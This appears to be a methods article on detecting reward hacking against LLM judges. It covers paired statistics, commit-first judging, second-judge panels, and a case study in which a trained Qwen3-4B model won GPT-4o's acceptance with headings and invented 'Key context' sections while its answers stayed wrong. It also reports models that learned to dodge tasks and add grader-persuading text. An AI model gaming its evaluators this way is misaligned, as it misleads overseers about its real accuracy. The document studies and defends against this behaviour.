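A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong outputs, so it can overstate it by at most 1 − accuracy, the share of outputs that are wrong. The table compares this limit with the gaps that Zhou measured. GSM-Plus is a related set of maths problems, and TruthfulQA consists of factual questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy before self-play | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
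|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

These limits use accuracy before training, which works here because accuracy barely changed. If accuracy falls, as it did in several of Haosen Wang's runs, the limit rises, so a team should use the candidate's current accuracy. In the running example, the candidate is right 58% of the time, so its pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most 42 points. The actual gap is 20 points, compared with 8 for the incumbent.

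The limit is also a reason to include hard items. If a candidate gets 95% of the items right, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 points, so gaming is hard to detect. On two of Gozel's four coding tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the first round, and no gap appeared.

### Having the judge answer first

Zhou also tried to repair the judge. One prompt showed the judge the candidate's answer, told it to solve the problem itself, and told it to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Another prompt required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and the candidate's answer counted as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% in the same 128-question test, even though the candidate's answer was still in the prompt. Gozel calls this commit-first judging.

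The method works because a judge that has solved a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times higher, so the judge's supposed recalculation must have relied heavily on the answer it was given.

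For the same reason, the method can fail when the judge's own solutions are usually wrong. In a coding experiment, Zhou let judges choose among 16 programs for each problem. Committing first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which solved most of the problems incorrectly.

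A much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had the same problem in Gozel's experiment. In two runs of the interval task, committing first reduced the number of gamed programs from 90 and 93 out of 96 to zero. On a task that involved reading durations written as text, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program for that task accepted malformed input. In one run, the selected programs had the same held-out score as the judge's program, 0.667, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

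A team can check for this weakness beforehand by having the judge solve the tasks and running its solutions through the held-out tests. Gozel did this for about 15 pence with Opus and 3 pence with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model solved the duration task in three attempts. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts and Opus in only one, so commit-first judging with Opus may have worked on that task partly by luck. Opus was also easier to fool than Haiku in the ordinary set-up, where Haiku let through only 4 of 96 gamed programs.

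Commit-first judging is rare in practice. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 relevant default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found none that used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, the version that failed in Zhou's test. Zhou's method also needs a final answer that a script can compare, so it doesn't apply directly to essays or advice.

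### Whether a second judge can stand in

A second judge isn't an objective measure, but for open-ended work it may be the only practical check on every item. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows what a second judge can catch and what it can miss. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small language models against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

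With the judges that didn't reason, most of the models in training eventually got the top score from their own judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell, so the second set of scores revealed the gaming. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold-standard scores but didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models had learned to avoid the task and add text that persuaded graders to give high marks. One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, placing it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to guard against this, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

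The reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers left out that step, the gold-standard scores fell again. This suggests that the small judges had picked up some of the large judge's weaknesses, so a model that learned to fool one could fool the other. Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in it and was fooled too. Agreement with the gold-standard judge also didn't predict which judges would produce models that could fool it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 and a 14-billion-parameter judge that had rubrics but didn't reason scored 89.7, yet only the reasoning judge produced such models.

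Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three frontier models from three companies worked well as a check on a weak training judge. In the medical run trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, they looked at the rubric points that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited at each checkpoint, and the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores stayed high. But the panel missed the problem with the strong training judge as long as it used the same rubric as that judge, because the error was in the rubric.

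Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on the same kind of test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges was much lower, at 0.07. But adding weaker judges for variety can lower accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven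 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A different kind of automated grader may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

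Optimization makes these shared errors more common. Zhou tested a strict panel that accepted an answer only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. After self-play against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest run and 65% on average over three runs. In the mildest run, the Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges rejected very few of the wrong answers it accepted. When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers. A larger judge not used in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

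A second judge is most likely to help when the candidate has exploited mistakes that only the first judge makes, as happened with GPT-4o-mini and with the judges that didn't reason. It can't detect the gaming when both judges reward the same thing, whether because one learned from the other, because they use the same rubric, or because both find the same wrong answers plausible. Its rejection of a gain is therefore stronger evidence than its approval. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. It recommends measuring the error for each pair of model and judge.

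To test whether a second judge misses the same errors as the first, a team can use a calibration set, which is a set of outputs with trusted labels, and measure how often the second judge accepts wrong outputs that the first judge accepted. If the second judge accepts 20% of all wrong outputs but 60% of the ones the first judge accepted, it will miss most of the gaming it was added to catch. The set has to include the candidate's outputs as well as the incumbent's.

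## Testing whether judge score and objective result have diverged

A team that has graded both versions with a judge and an objective measure has to decide whether the two results really disagree or whether the disagreement could be due to chance in which test items it picked. The usual tool is a paired comparison, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes for language models. Miller treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimates how much the measured difference would vary from one sample to another.

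### The procedure

1. Choose the items before looking at any results, and leave out any that someone used to train, tune or select the candidate.
2. Run both versions on every item, with the sampling settings they will have in use. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, seems like an easy way to get steadier results. But Miller shows that it can shift a model's average score, and in one of his examples it triples the variation between items.
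3. Grade every output with the objective measure and with the judge. Use the same judge version, prompt and settings for both models, and regrade the incumbent instead of reusing its old scores.
4. For each item, subtract the incumbent's result from the candidate's. With pass-or-fail grades, this paired difference is +1 if the candidate gained the item, −1 if it lost the item and 0 if nothing changed. Do this separately for the judge and the objective measure.
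5. Average the paired differences for each measure and calculate a 95% interval.
6. For each item, subtract the objective difference from the judge difference. The average of these numbers is the size of the divergence, and it gets its own interval.

The third step is easy to neglect because the old scores already exist, but a team that compares a candidate's new scores with an incumbent's old ones may be measuring a change in the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had several judges rank the same ten models. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), small changes to the wording of the judge's prompt flipped 25% of outcomes.

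The formulas are the same for any measure:

change = sum of paired differences ÷ number of items

standard error = √(variance of paired differences ÷ number of items)

95% interval = change ± 1.96 × standard error

With pass-or-fail grades, the team only needs to count the items gained and lost. If n is the number of items, then:

standard error ≈ √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² ÷ n) ÷ n

### The running example

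The hypothetical team has 1,000 items. By the objective measure, the candidate gets 50 items right that the incumbent got wrong, and 90 wrong that the incumbent got right. The judge accepts the candidate's output on 140 items where it rejected the incumbent's, and does the reverse on 60. Changes below are in percentage points.

| | Items gained | Items lost | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
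|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective measure | 50 | 90 | −4.0 | 1.18 | −6.3 to −1.7 |
| Judge | 140 | 60 | +8.0 | 1.39 | 5.3 to 10.7 |
| Divergence | – | – | 12.0 | about 1.8 | 8.4 to 15.6 |

None of the three intervals includes zero, so chance in the choice of items is an unlikely explanation for any of these changes.

The standard error of the divergence assumes that the judge's changes and the objective changes are uncorrelated across items. In general:

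(standard error of divergence)² = J² + O² − 2 × r × J × O

J and O are the standard errors of the judge change and the objective change, and r is the correlation between the two sets of paired differences. If the judge tends to accept an answer when it becomes right, r is positive and the divergence is measured more precisely than in the table. At r = 0.3, its standard error is about 1.5. A team that follows the sixth step doesn't need to know r, because subtracting item by item accounts for the correlation. The conclusion in this example is the same for any r. Even at r = −1, the worst case, the standard error is 2.6 and the interval runs from 7 to 17 points.

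The drop from 62% to 58% is detectable here only because the comparison is paired. If the team treated the two accuracies as results from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be 2.19 points and the interval would run from −8.3 to +0.3, which includes zero. Some items are hard for both versions and some are easy for both. An unpaired comparison counts that variation as uncertainty, and pairing removes it. Miller recommends pairing even for unrelated models, since many of the same questions are usually hard for both. The overlap should be even greater between an incumbent and a candidate trained from it.

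Even with pairing, a small test set can miss a real drop in accuracy. With 100 items and the same rates, the candidate loses 9 items and gains 5. The change is still −4 points, but the standard error is now 3.7 and the interval runs from −11.3 to +3.3. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time. The team would not detect the drop, even though it is as large as before. The divergence interval would barely exclude zero, at about 0.7 to 23.3, so the team might suspect that the measures disagree but couldn't tell whether accuracy had fallen.

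It is better to calculate before the run how small a difference the test can detect. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors for the paired test. At the rates in the example, that is 3.3 points with 1,000 items and 10.5 points with 100. Detecting a 4-point fall would take about 680 items. Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

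### The four possible outcomes

The judge score either rises or doesn't, and the objective result either falls or doesn't.

| Judge score | Objective result | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | This is a strong divergence. The team should hold the candidate back until it knows the cause. |
| Up | Not down | If the objective result rose, it supports the judge's verdict. If it stayed flat, this is a weak divergence. If the interval is wide, the team needs more items. |
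| Not up | Down | The candidate did worse on the objective measure, and there is no judge gain to set against that. |
| Not up | Not down | There is no improvement that could have been gamed. If the objective result rose, the judge may be underrating the candidate. |

The judge score and objective result are most informative when they move in opposite directions, because a better-than-chance judge with the same error rates on both versions can shrink a real difference but not reverse it. If both changes are too large to be chance, the judge's error rates must differ between the versions, provided that the objective measure is right and the judge is grading the same quality. The error rates can differ even if nobody optimized the candidate against the judge, as Fiedler's comparison of two untuned models showed.

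The formula for the pass rate, which Lee and colleagues also use, shows how much of the 12-point divergence comes from a change in the judge's errors. Suppose again that the judge accepts 90% of right outputs from both versions, so that it accepts about 37% of the incumbent's wrong ones. If those rates had stayed the same, the fall in accuracy from 62% to 58% would have lowered the pass rate from 70% to about 68%, but it rose to 78%. About 10 of the 12 points therefore come from a change in the judge's errors, and the other 2 from the ordinary tendency of an imperfect judge to understate differences in accuracy.

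That tendency also means that a divergence of zero doesn't show that the judge is scoring as it did before. Suppose the earlier judge, whose score rises 6 points when accuracy rises 10, instead shows a 10-point rise. The divergence is zero, but 4 of the judge's points came from something other than the accuracy gain. If accuracy falls 10 points, the same judge's score should fall 6, so subtracting the accuracy change from the judge change gives +4 without any gaming. A team should therefore check that the judge score rose before calling the difference a divergence.

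"Not down" is the easiest result to misread. In the 100-item test, the objective interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 11 points. A team can call a result flat only if the interval is narrow enough to rule out any loss the team would care about. Nor can the team infer a divergence just because the judge's interval excludes zero and the objective one doesn't. Suppose the judge score rises by 3 points (0.5 to 5.5) and accuracy rises by 1 point (−1.3 to 3.3). Only the judge's gain is statistically clear, but the difference between the gains is 2 points, with an interval of roughly −1.4 to 5.4 if the changes are uncorrelated, which is consistent with both measures having improved equally.

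### Other statistics for the same question

Teams also use other metrics to track agreement between a judge and an objective measure. The table gives four of them for the running example, where the judge again accepts 90% of correct outputs.

| Statistic | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge pass rate minus accuracy | 8 points | 20 points |
| Judge-accepted outputs that fail the objective measure | 20% | 33% |
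| Correlation between judge and objective verdicts | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Items on which the verdicts disagree | 20% | 32% |

All four get worse here, but they can point in different directions in other cases.

The change in the first row, from 8 to 20 points, is the 12-point divergence. Wahi uses the same quantity to distinguish a gap that existed at the start from one that optimization has widened. The subtraction is meaningful only if both measures use the same scale. A team whose judge gives marks from 1 to 10 could set a pass mark in advance or report the two changes side by side. Wahi advises reporting them separately even when the scales match, since a 12-point divergence could also mean that the judge score rose by 14 points and accuracy by 2.

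One practical advantage of using the share of accepted outputs that fail the objective measure is that the team can read those outputs. In the example, the candidate has 258 of them, and any weakness in the judge should be visible there. As a test statistic, the share is less reliable because it depends on accuracy as well as on the judge. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the fall in accuracy alone would have raised the share from 20% to 23%. The share can also fall when the judge has become much easier to fool, if the candidate has really improved. For example, if accuracy rose to 80% while the judge's false-positive rate rose from 37% to 60%, the share would fall to 14%.

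Per-item disagreement is simple to calculate, but it ignores the direction of the errors. On 1,000 outputs, a judge that wrongly accepts 100 and wrongly rejects 100 others disagrees with the objective measure 20% of the time, yet estimates average accuracy correctly. A judge that wrongly accepts 200 and wrongly rejects none has the same disagreement rate but overstates accuracy by 20 percentage points.

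Low disagreement is also weak evidence when the reference consists of human preferences, because people may respond to the same superficial features as the judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the labels in five public datasets from the surface form of the answers alone. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of them, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

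Two graders' scores can also correlate well when the graders disagree about the size of a change. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs. Each pair had a raw version, reconstructed from compiled software, and a version that a language model had tidied up. The rank correlation between the judge and the human was 0.77, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. They disagreed mostly about how bad the raw code was. With a single human rater and no independent check on either grader, it isn't clear which one was wrong.

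### How a good correlation can hide a poor judge

A correlation can also look good when the judge is bad at the comparison that matters. Landesberg (2026, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores.

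Over all the answers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47. Many teams would accept a judge on that basis. But when the judge was used to pick the best of the four answers to each prompt, it chose the right one 31.6% of the time, and random choice would manage about 25%. Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

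recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was only 21%.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If all four answers to an easy question are good and all four answers to an obscure one are poor, a judge that notices this will correlate with the reference even if it can't tell the answers to either question apart. After Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation between judge and reference scores fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

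The choice of test cases can make the overall correlation even more misleading. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The judge was no better at choosing between similar answers, but the data now included some very easy comparisons.

In one test on 7,000 pairs of answers, having the judge say which answer was better, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs were easy because they included an unhelpful answer, which inflates both recovery figures. In a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four answers, recovery was lower with pairwise judging than with separate scores, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for GPT-5. Those runs covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are a reason to test pairwise judging on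 the task at hand before switching to it.

Like best-of-n selection, a promotion decision compares answers to the same item, but the team averages over many items, so random mistakes about individual answers tend to cancel. Landesberg accepts that overall figures can be appropriate for comparing whole models. However, a bias towards one version doesn't cancel, and it hardly affects a correlation. If the hypothetical team pools all 2,000 outputs from both versions, the correlation between its judge and its objective measure is 0.45, close to Landesberg's 0.47, yet this judge favours the less accurate version by 8 points. The correlation r in the standard error formula is more useful because it compares changes on the same item. But r stays the same if the judge adds a fixed bonus to every one of the candidate's answers, so it can't replace the divergence itself.

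### Related items and repeated runs

The standard errors so far assume that the items are independent. But many test sets contain groups of related items, such as ten questions about one document or the same question in several languages. If a candidate misreads the document, it may lose all ten questions, which gives the team evidence of only one failure.

The remedy is to calculate the error from groups. Subtract the average change from each paired difference, add up the results within each group, square each group's total, and then:

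clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) ÷ number of items

Miller found that, on results from Anthropic's models, this made the standard error 1.1 times as large for RACE-H (a reading test), 1.9 times as large for MGSM (the same maths problems in several languages) and 3 times as large for DROP (another reading test). These figures are for a single model's score, and the effect on a paired difference may be smaller or larger. In the running example, any factor above about 1.7 would widen the objective interval enough to include zero. Rewriting each of 100 items in ten ways therefore doesn't give a team the precision of 1,000 items.

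Repeated judge runs also produce related data. A judge can give different verdicts on the same output, even when the team fixes the model version and sets the temperature to zero. In Ayyagari's experiments, which covered four judges on one cloud platform, the chance that two runs gave different verdicts on an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, it was about 5%. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on about one item in eight, and on those items two runs differed about 40% of the time.

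This noise mostly averages out over a large test set. With Gemini as the judge, the same models beat the benchmark's baseline in all ten runs. Ayyagari also checked whether each model on the Arena-Hard leaderboard was clearly better than the one directly below it. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to call, and a perfectly consistent judge would not have changed that number, because the uncertainty came mainly from the limited number of prompts.

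If a team has money for more grading, it should usually spend it on new items first, then on new answers to existing items. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers to each question from each model and had its judges grade each answer three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between answers as between gradings of the same answer. Miller calculates that, when question difficulty is evenly spread, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The team should average each item's scores before calculating the paired difference, because treating nine gradings of one item as nine items makes the confidence interval too narrow.

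Running the judge several times is more useful when individual verdicts matter, such as when a team is choosing which accepted outputs to read. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a single run over 100 questions gets about 14 pairwise outcomes wrong, and that a majority vote over 11 runs reduces this to about 5. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs so that a team can report how often its judge's verdicts change between runs. But repetition reduces only random variation, so a judge that favors confident endings will probably still do so in most runs.

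### Splitting the results by difficulty

An average over all items can understate a problem that affects only some of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the test set, and it allows the judge's estimated error rates to differ between parts of the data. Difficulty is an obvious way to divide the items, because models give more wrong answers on hard items for a judge to accept, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems.

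Suppose 600 of the team's items are easy and 400 are hard. These figures add up to the totals in the running example:

| Items | Objective: gained, lost | Objective change | Judge: gained, lost | Judge change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 20, 20 | 0.0 | 40, 30 | +1.7 |
| 400 hard | 30, 70 | −10.0 | 100, 30 | +17.5 |

The candidate is no worse on easy items, but on hard ones its accuracy falls by 10 points while its judge score rises by 17.5. That is a divergence of 27.5 points, more than twice the overall figure, so the team knows to look at the hard items. A test set made up mostly of easy items would have shown almost no divergence.

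The difficulty labels should not come from the results being compared. If the team labels an item easy because the incumbent got it right in this run, the candidate can only tie or lose on the easy items, and can only tie or win on the hard ones. The split will then show a pattern even if the two versions are equally good. Using results from an earlier model or labels from the item writers avoids this. The team should also choose a few groups in advance, because if it checks many groups, some will diverge by chance.

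### Following the scores over several checkpoints

When the candidate comes from a training run, the team can usually evaluate earlier checkpoints on the same items to see how the judge score and the objective result diverged. This fits Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which is based on rates of change.

Suppose the judge pass rate exceeds accuracy by 8 points for the incumbent, by 11, 14 and 17 at three later checkpoints, and by 20 for the candidate. We would expect a steady rise like this if training kept rewarding the judge's mistakes. If the gap had stayed at 8 points through those three checkpoints and then jumped to 20 for the candidate, the team should first check whether someone had changed the prompt or the grading software. A jump doesn't rule out gaming, because the biased features in Wang and colleagues' experiments usually spread quickly once hacking began.

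Fitting a line to the gap also uses more data than comparing the first and last checkpoints. With eleven evenly spaced checkpoints and independent errors, it makes the standard error of the total rise about a third smaller. Because the same items appear at every checkpoint, the team should fit a slope for each item, average the slopes, and calculate the standard error across items as before.

Estimating when hacking began is harder than showing that the gap has grown. In five of the six runs where Wang and colleagues saw hacking, changing their detection thresholds moved the estimated start by at most 46 steps. In the sixth, the run with the format bias, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

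Fitting a straight line can also hide a reversal. If accuracy at five checkpoints is 60%, 63%, 64%, 63% and 60%, the fitted slope and the difference between the first and last are both zero, even though accuracy has been falling since the third checkpoint. Gao and colleagues described this rise and fall. A team that compared only the candidate with the incumbent would see a weak divergence and miss the better model in between, so the team should plot both scores and look at the most recent changes separately.

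The plot has to include the objective measure alongside the judge score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward was the sum of points for correct answers and points for certain behaviours, so the model could earn the behaviour points even when its answer was wrong. At step 1,302 the reward was still rising while accuracy was falling, and this was visible only in the accuracy on held-out problems.

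## Finding out whether a divergence is gaming

The hypothetical team knows that its judge and its objective measure disagree by 12 points and that chance in the choice of items is an unlikely cause. It doesn't yet know whether the candidate is gaming the judge, whether the objective test is broken, or whether the two measures grade different qualities. Five checks help to separate these explanations. It makes sense to start with the cheap ones, because they can make the others unnecessary:

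1. Run the same judge again on the saved outputs, to see whether its verdicts are stable.
2. Read outputs on which the judge and the objective measure disagree, to see which one is wrong.
3. Compare the style of the two versions' outputs, to find features that the judge may be rewarding.
4. Change the form of the outputs, keep the content, and have the judge grade them again, to see whether those features cause the higher score.
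5. Give a sample to graders who don't know which version wrote what, to settle the cases that are still in doubt.

### A jump in one run out of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a team that went through most of these checks. The team was training four small open models with four mixes of rewards, 16 runs in all, for a project on when models should decline to answer, not on gaming. In one mix, every question came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, and the model earned a reward when GPT-4o accepted the answer. The team also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it never used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

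For about 400 steps, Qwen3-4B with the HotpotQA-only reward scored around 5% on SimpleQA, then climbed to about 95% over the next few hundred steps. None of the other 15 runs behaved like this. Su's team then checked, for 150 SimpleQA questions, whether each model's responses at the end of training contained the reference answer or its main words.

| Model and training reward | Response contains reference answer | Judge accepts | Accepted responses without reference answer |
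|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The judge accepted 47 of the suspect model's responses, and 40 of those were wrong by this check. The suspect model's judge score was 26 points higher than the untrained model's, while its number of matches was lower, at 10 compared with 12, which is a weak divergence. The check is crude, since it fails a correct answer in different words and passes a wrong answer that mentions the right name. But it disagreed with the judge on only one of the eight responses that the judge accepted from the untrained model, so crude matching is unlikely to explain disagreement on 40 out of 47.

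The 95% in the training curve and the 31.3% in the final sample are different measurements, and Su doesn't explain the gap between them. HotpotQA has a similar gap, from a peak of about 95% to a final 50.7%. The score may have fallen late in training, or the two evaluations may have used different settings. Su reports reference matches only for the final sample, so it would be wrong to combine the 95% with the 6.7%.

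### Rerunning the judge

Su's team had GPT-4o grade the suspect model's responses five times. On SimpleQA it accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 95% to 97% of responses got the same grade every time. So random variation in the judge can't account for a 26-point gain.

Other judges are much less steady. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the most consistent judge on the MT-Bench chat benchmark gave the same verdict across all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

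A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be biased, for example if it always picks the first answer regardless of quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. Yet when every pair of answers appeared in both orders, Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%.

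Like the original comparison, the rerun needs a fixed judge version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The update changed 37% to 59% of the top-rated 30% of proposals, depending on the model. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a different, specific rationale for each.

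### Reading the disputed outputs

In the running example, 258 of the candidate's outputs and 142 of the incumbent's passed the judge and failed the objective measure. Someone should read a random sample from each group. If an output is right, the objective measure was wrong to fail it. If it is wrong in a way the judge should have caught, the judge was wrong to pass it. If it meets the judge's rubric but fails a test of something else, the two may measure different qualities.

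It is tempting to read only the candidate's outputs, but a faulty test probably failed some of the incumbent's right answers too. Suppose a share s of the disputed outputs is right, and the share is the same for both versions. The corrected counts are:

candidate = 580 + 258 × s

incumbent = 620 + 142 × s

These are equal when s is about 34%. If s is lower, the candidate is still less accurate. If the fault affected only the candidate, for example because it writes numbers in a form that the script can't read, 40 wrongly failed answers, or 16% of the 258, would cancel the whole fall in accuracy.

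### Comparing style

Su's team read the suspect model's responses and found that they differed from those in every other run. On HotpotQA, 59% contained Markdown headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The responses were also longer and used more bold text and bullet points. Su argues that none of these differences changes the facts in the answer, but that is doubtful for the "Key context" sections, because an invented passage adds claims, and the judge may have been persuaded by those claims rather than by the layout.

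A change in style isn't evidence of gaming on its own, because a candidate may have good reasons to use more headings. It is more useful to look at the wrong outputs and see whether the judge accepts more of those that have the feature. The hypothetical team might find this:

| Wrong outputs | Incumbent: accepted by judge | Candidate: accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|
| With headings | 29 of 40 (73%) | 220 of 300 (73%) |
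| Without headings | 113 of 340 (33%) | 38 of 120 (32%) |

The judge treats the two versions alike once headings are taken into account. Its false-positive rate rose from 37% to 61% because most of the candidate's wrong outputs have headings and few of the incumbent's do.

This is still only a correlation. Outputs with headings may also be longer or more confident, and the judge may be responding to that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for reward models in *RATE*. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negative reviews. Commonly suspected biases need testing too. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although earlier research had often reported a preference for long answers.

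### Changing the form and keeping the content

Su's team tested the effect of format directly. They told GPT-4o to add headings, bullets and structure to the saved responses without changing the answers, and then had it judge the new versions. They repeated the test with a second reformatter, which Su labels "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are different models. The table gives the change in the share of responses that the judge accepted.

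| Qwen3-4B trained on | Test | Before | Change, GPT-4o reformatting | Change, second reformatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | SimpleQA | 5.3% | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | +12.0 | +17.3 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| Nothing further | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +7.3 | +12.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +12.7 | +15.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | −4.0 | −5.3 |

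The other models gained 7 to 17 points, which is good evidence that this judge rewards structure. Su concludes that the suspect model "barely moves" because it has already found the style the judge likes best. Three of its four results fit that explanation, but the fourth is a gain of 10.0 points, or 15 of the 150 questions, compared with 18 for the untrained model. With the second reformatter, the suspect model lost two questions. So on SimpleQA, the evidence that it was already getting all it could from the judge's preference for structure depends on which model did the reformatting.

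Structure also doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. After reformatting, the judge accepted 17% to 20% of the untrained model's SimpleQA responses, compared with 31.3% of the suspect model's. Ordinary headings and bullets would account for about 12 to 15 of the 26 points. The rest may come from details of the suspect model's style or from the context it invented.

The reformatter may also have changed some answers. GPT-4o could have corrected factual errors while reformatting, and Su doesn't report checking the reformatted responses against the reference answers. A team that has an objective measure can run it again after reformatting. If accuracy changes, the reformatter altered the content as well as the format.

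The team later replaced the long grading prompt, which contained worked examples, with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su has seen no gaming since, but only one of the original 16 runs had shown any, so this is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer. Regrading the suspect model's saved responses with the new prompt would be a more direct test.

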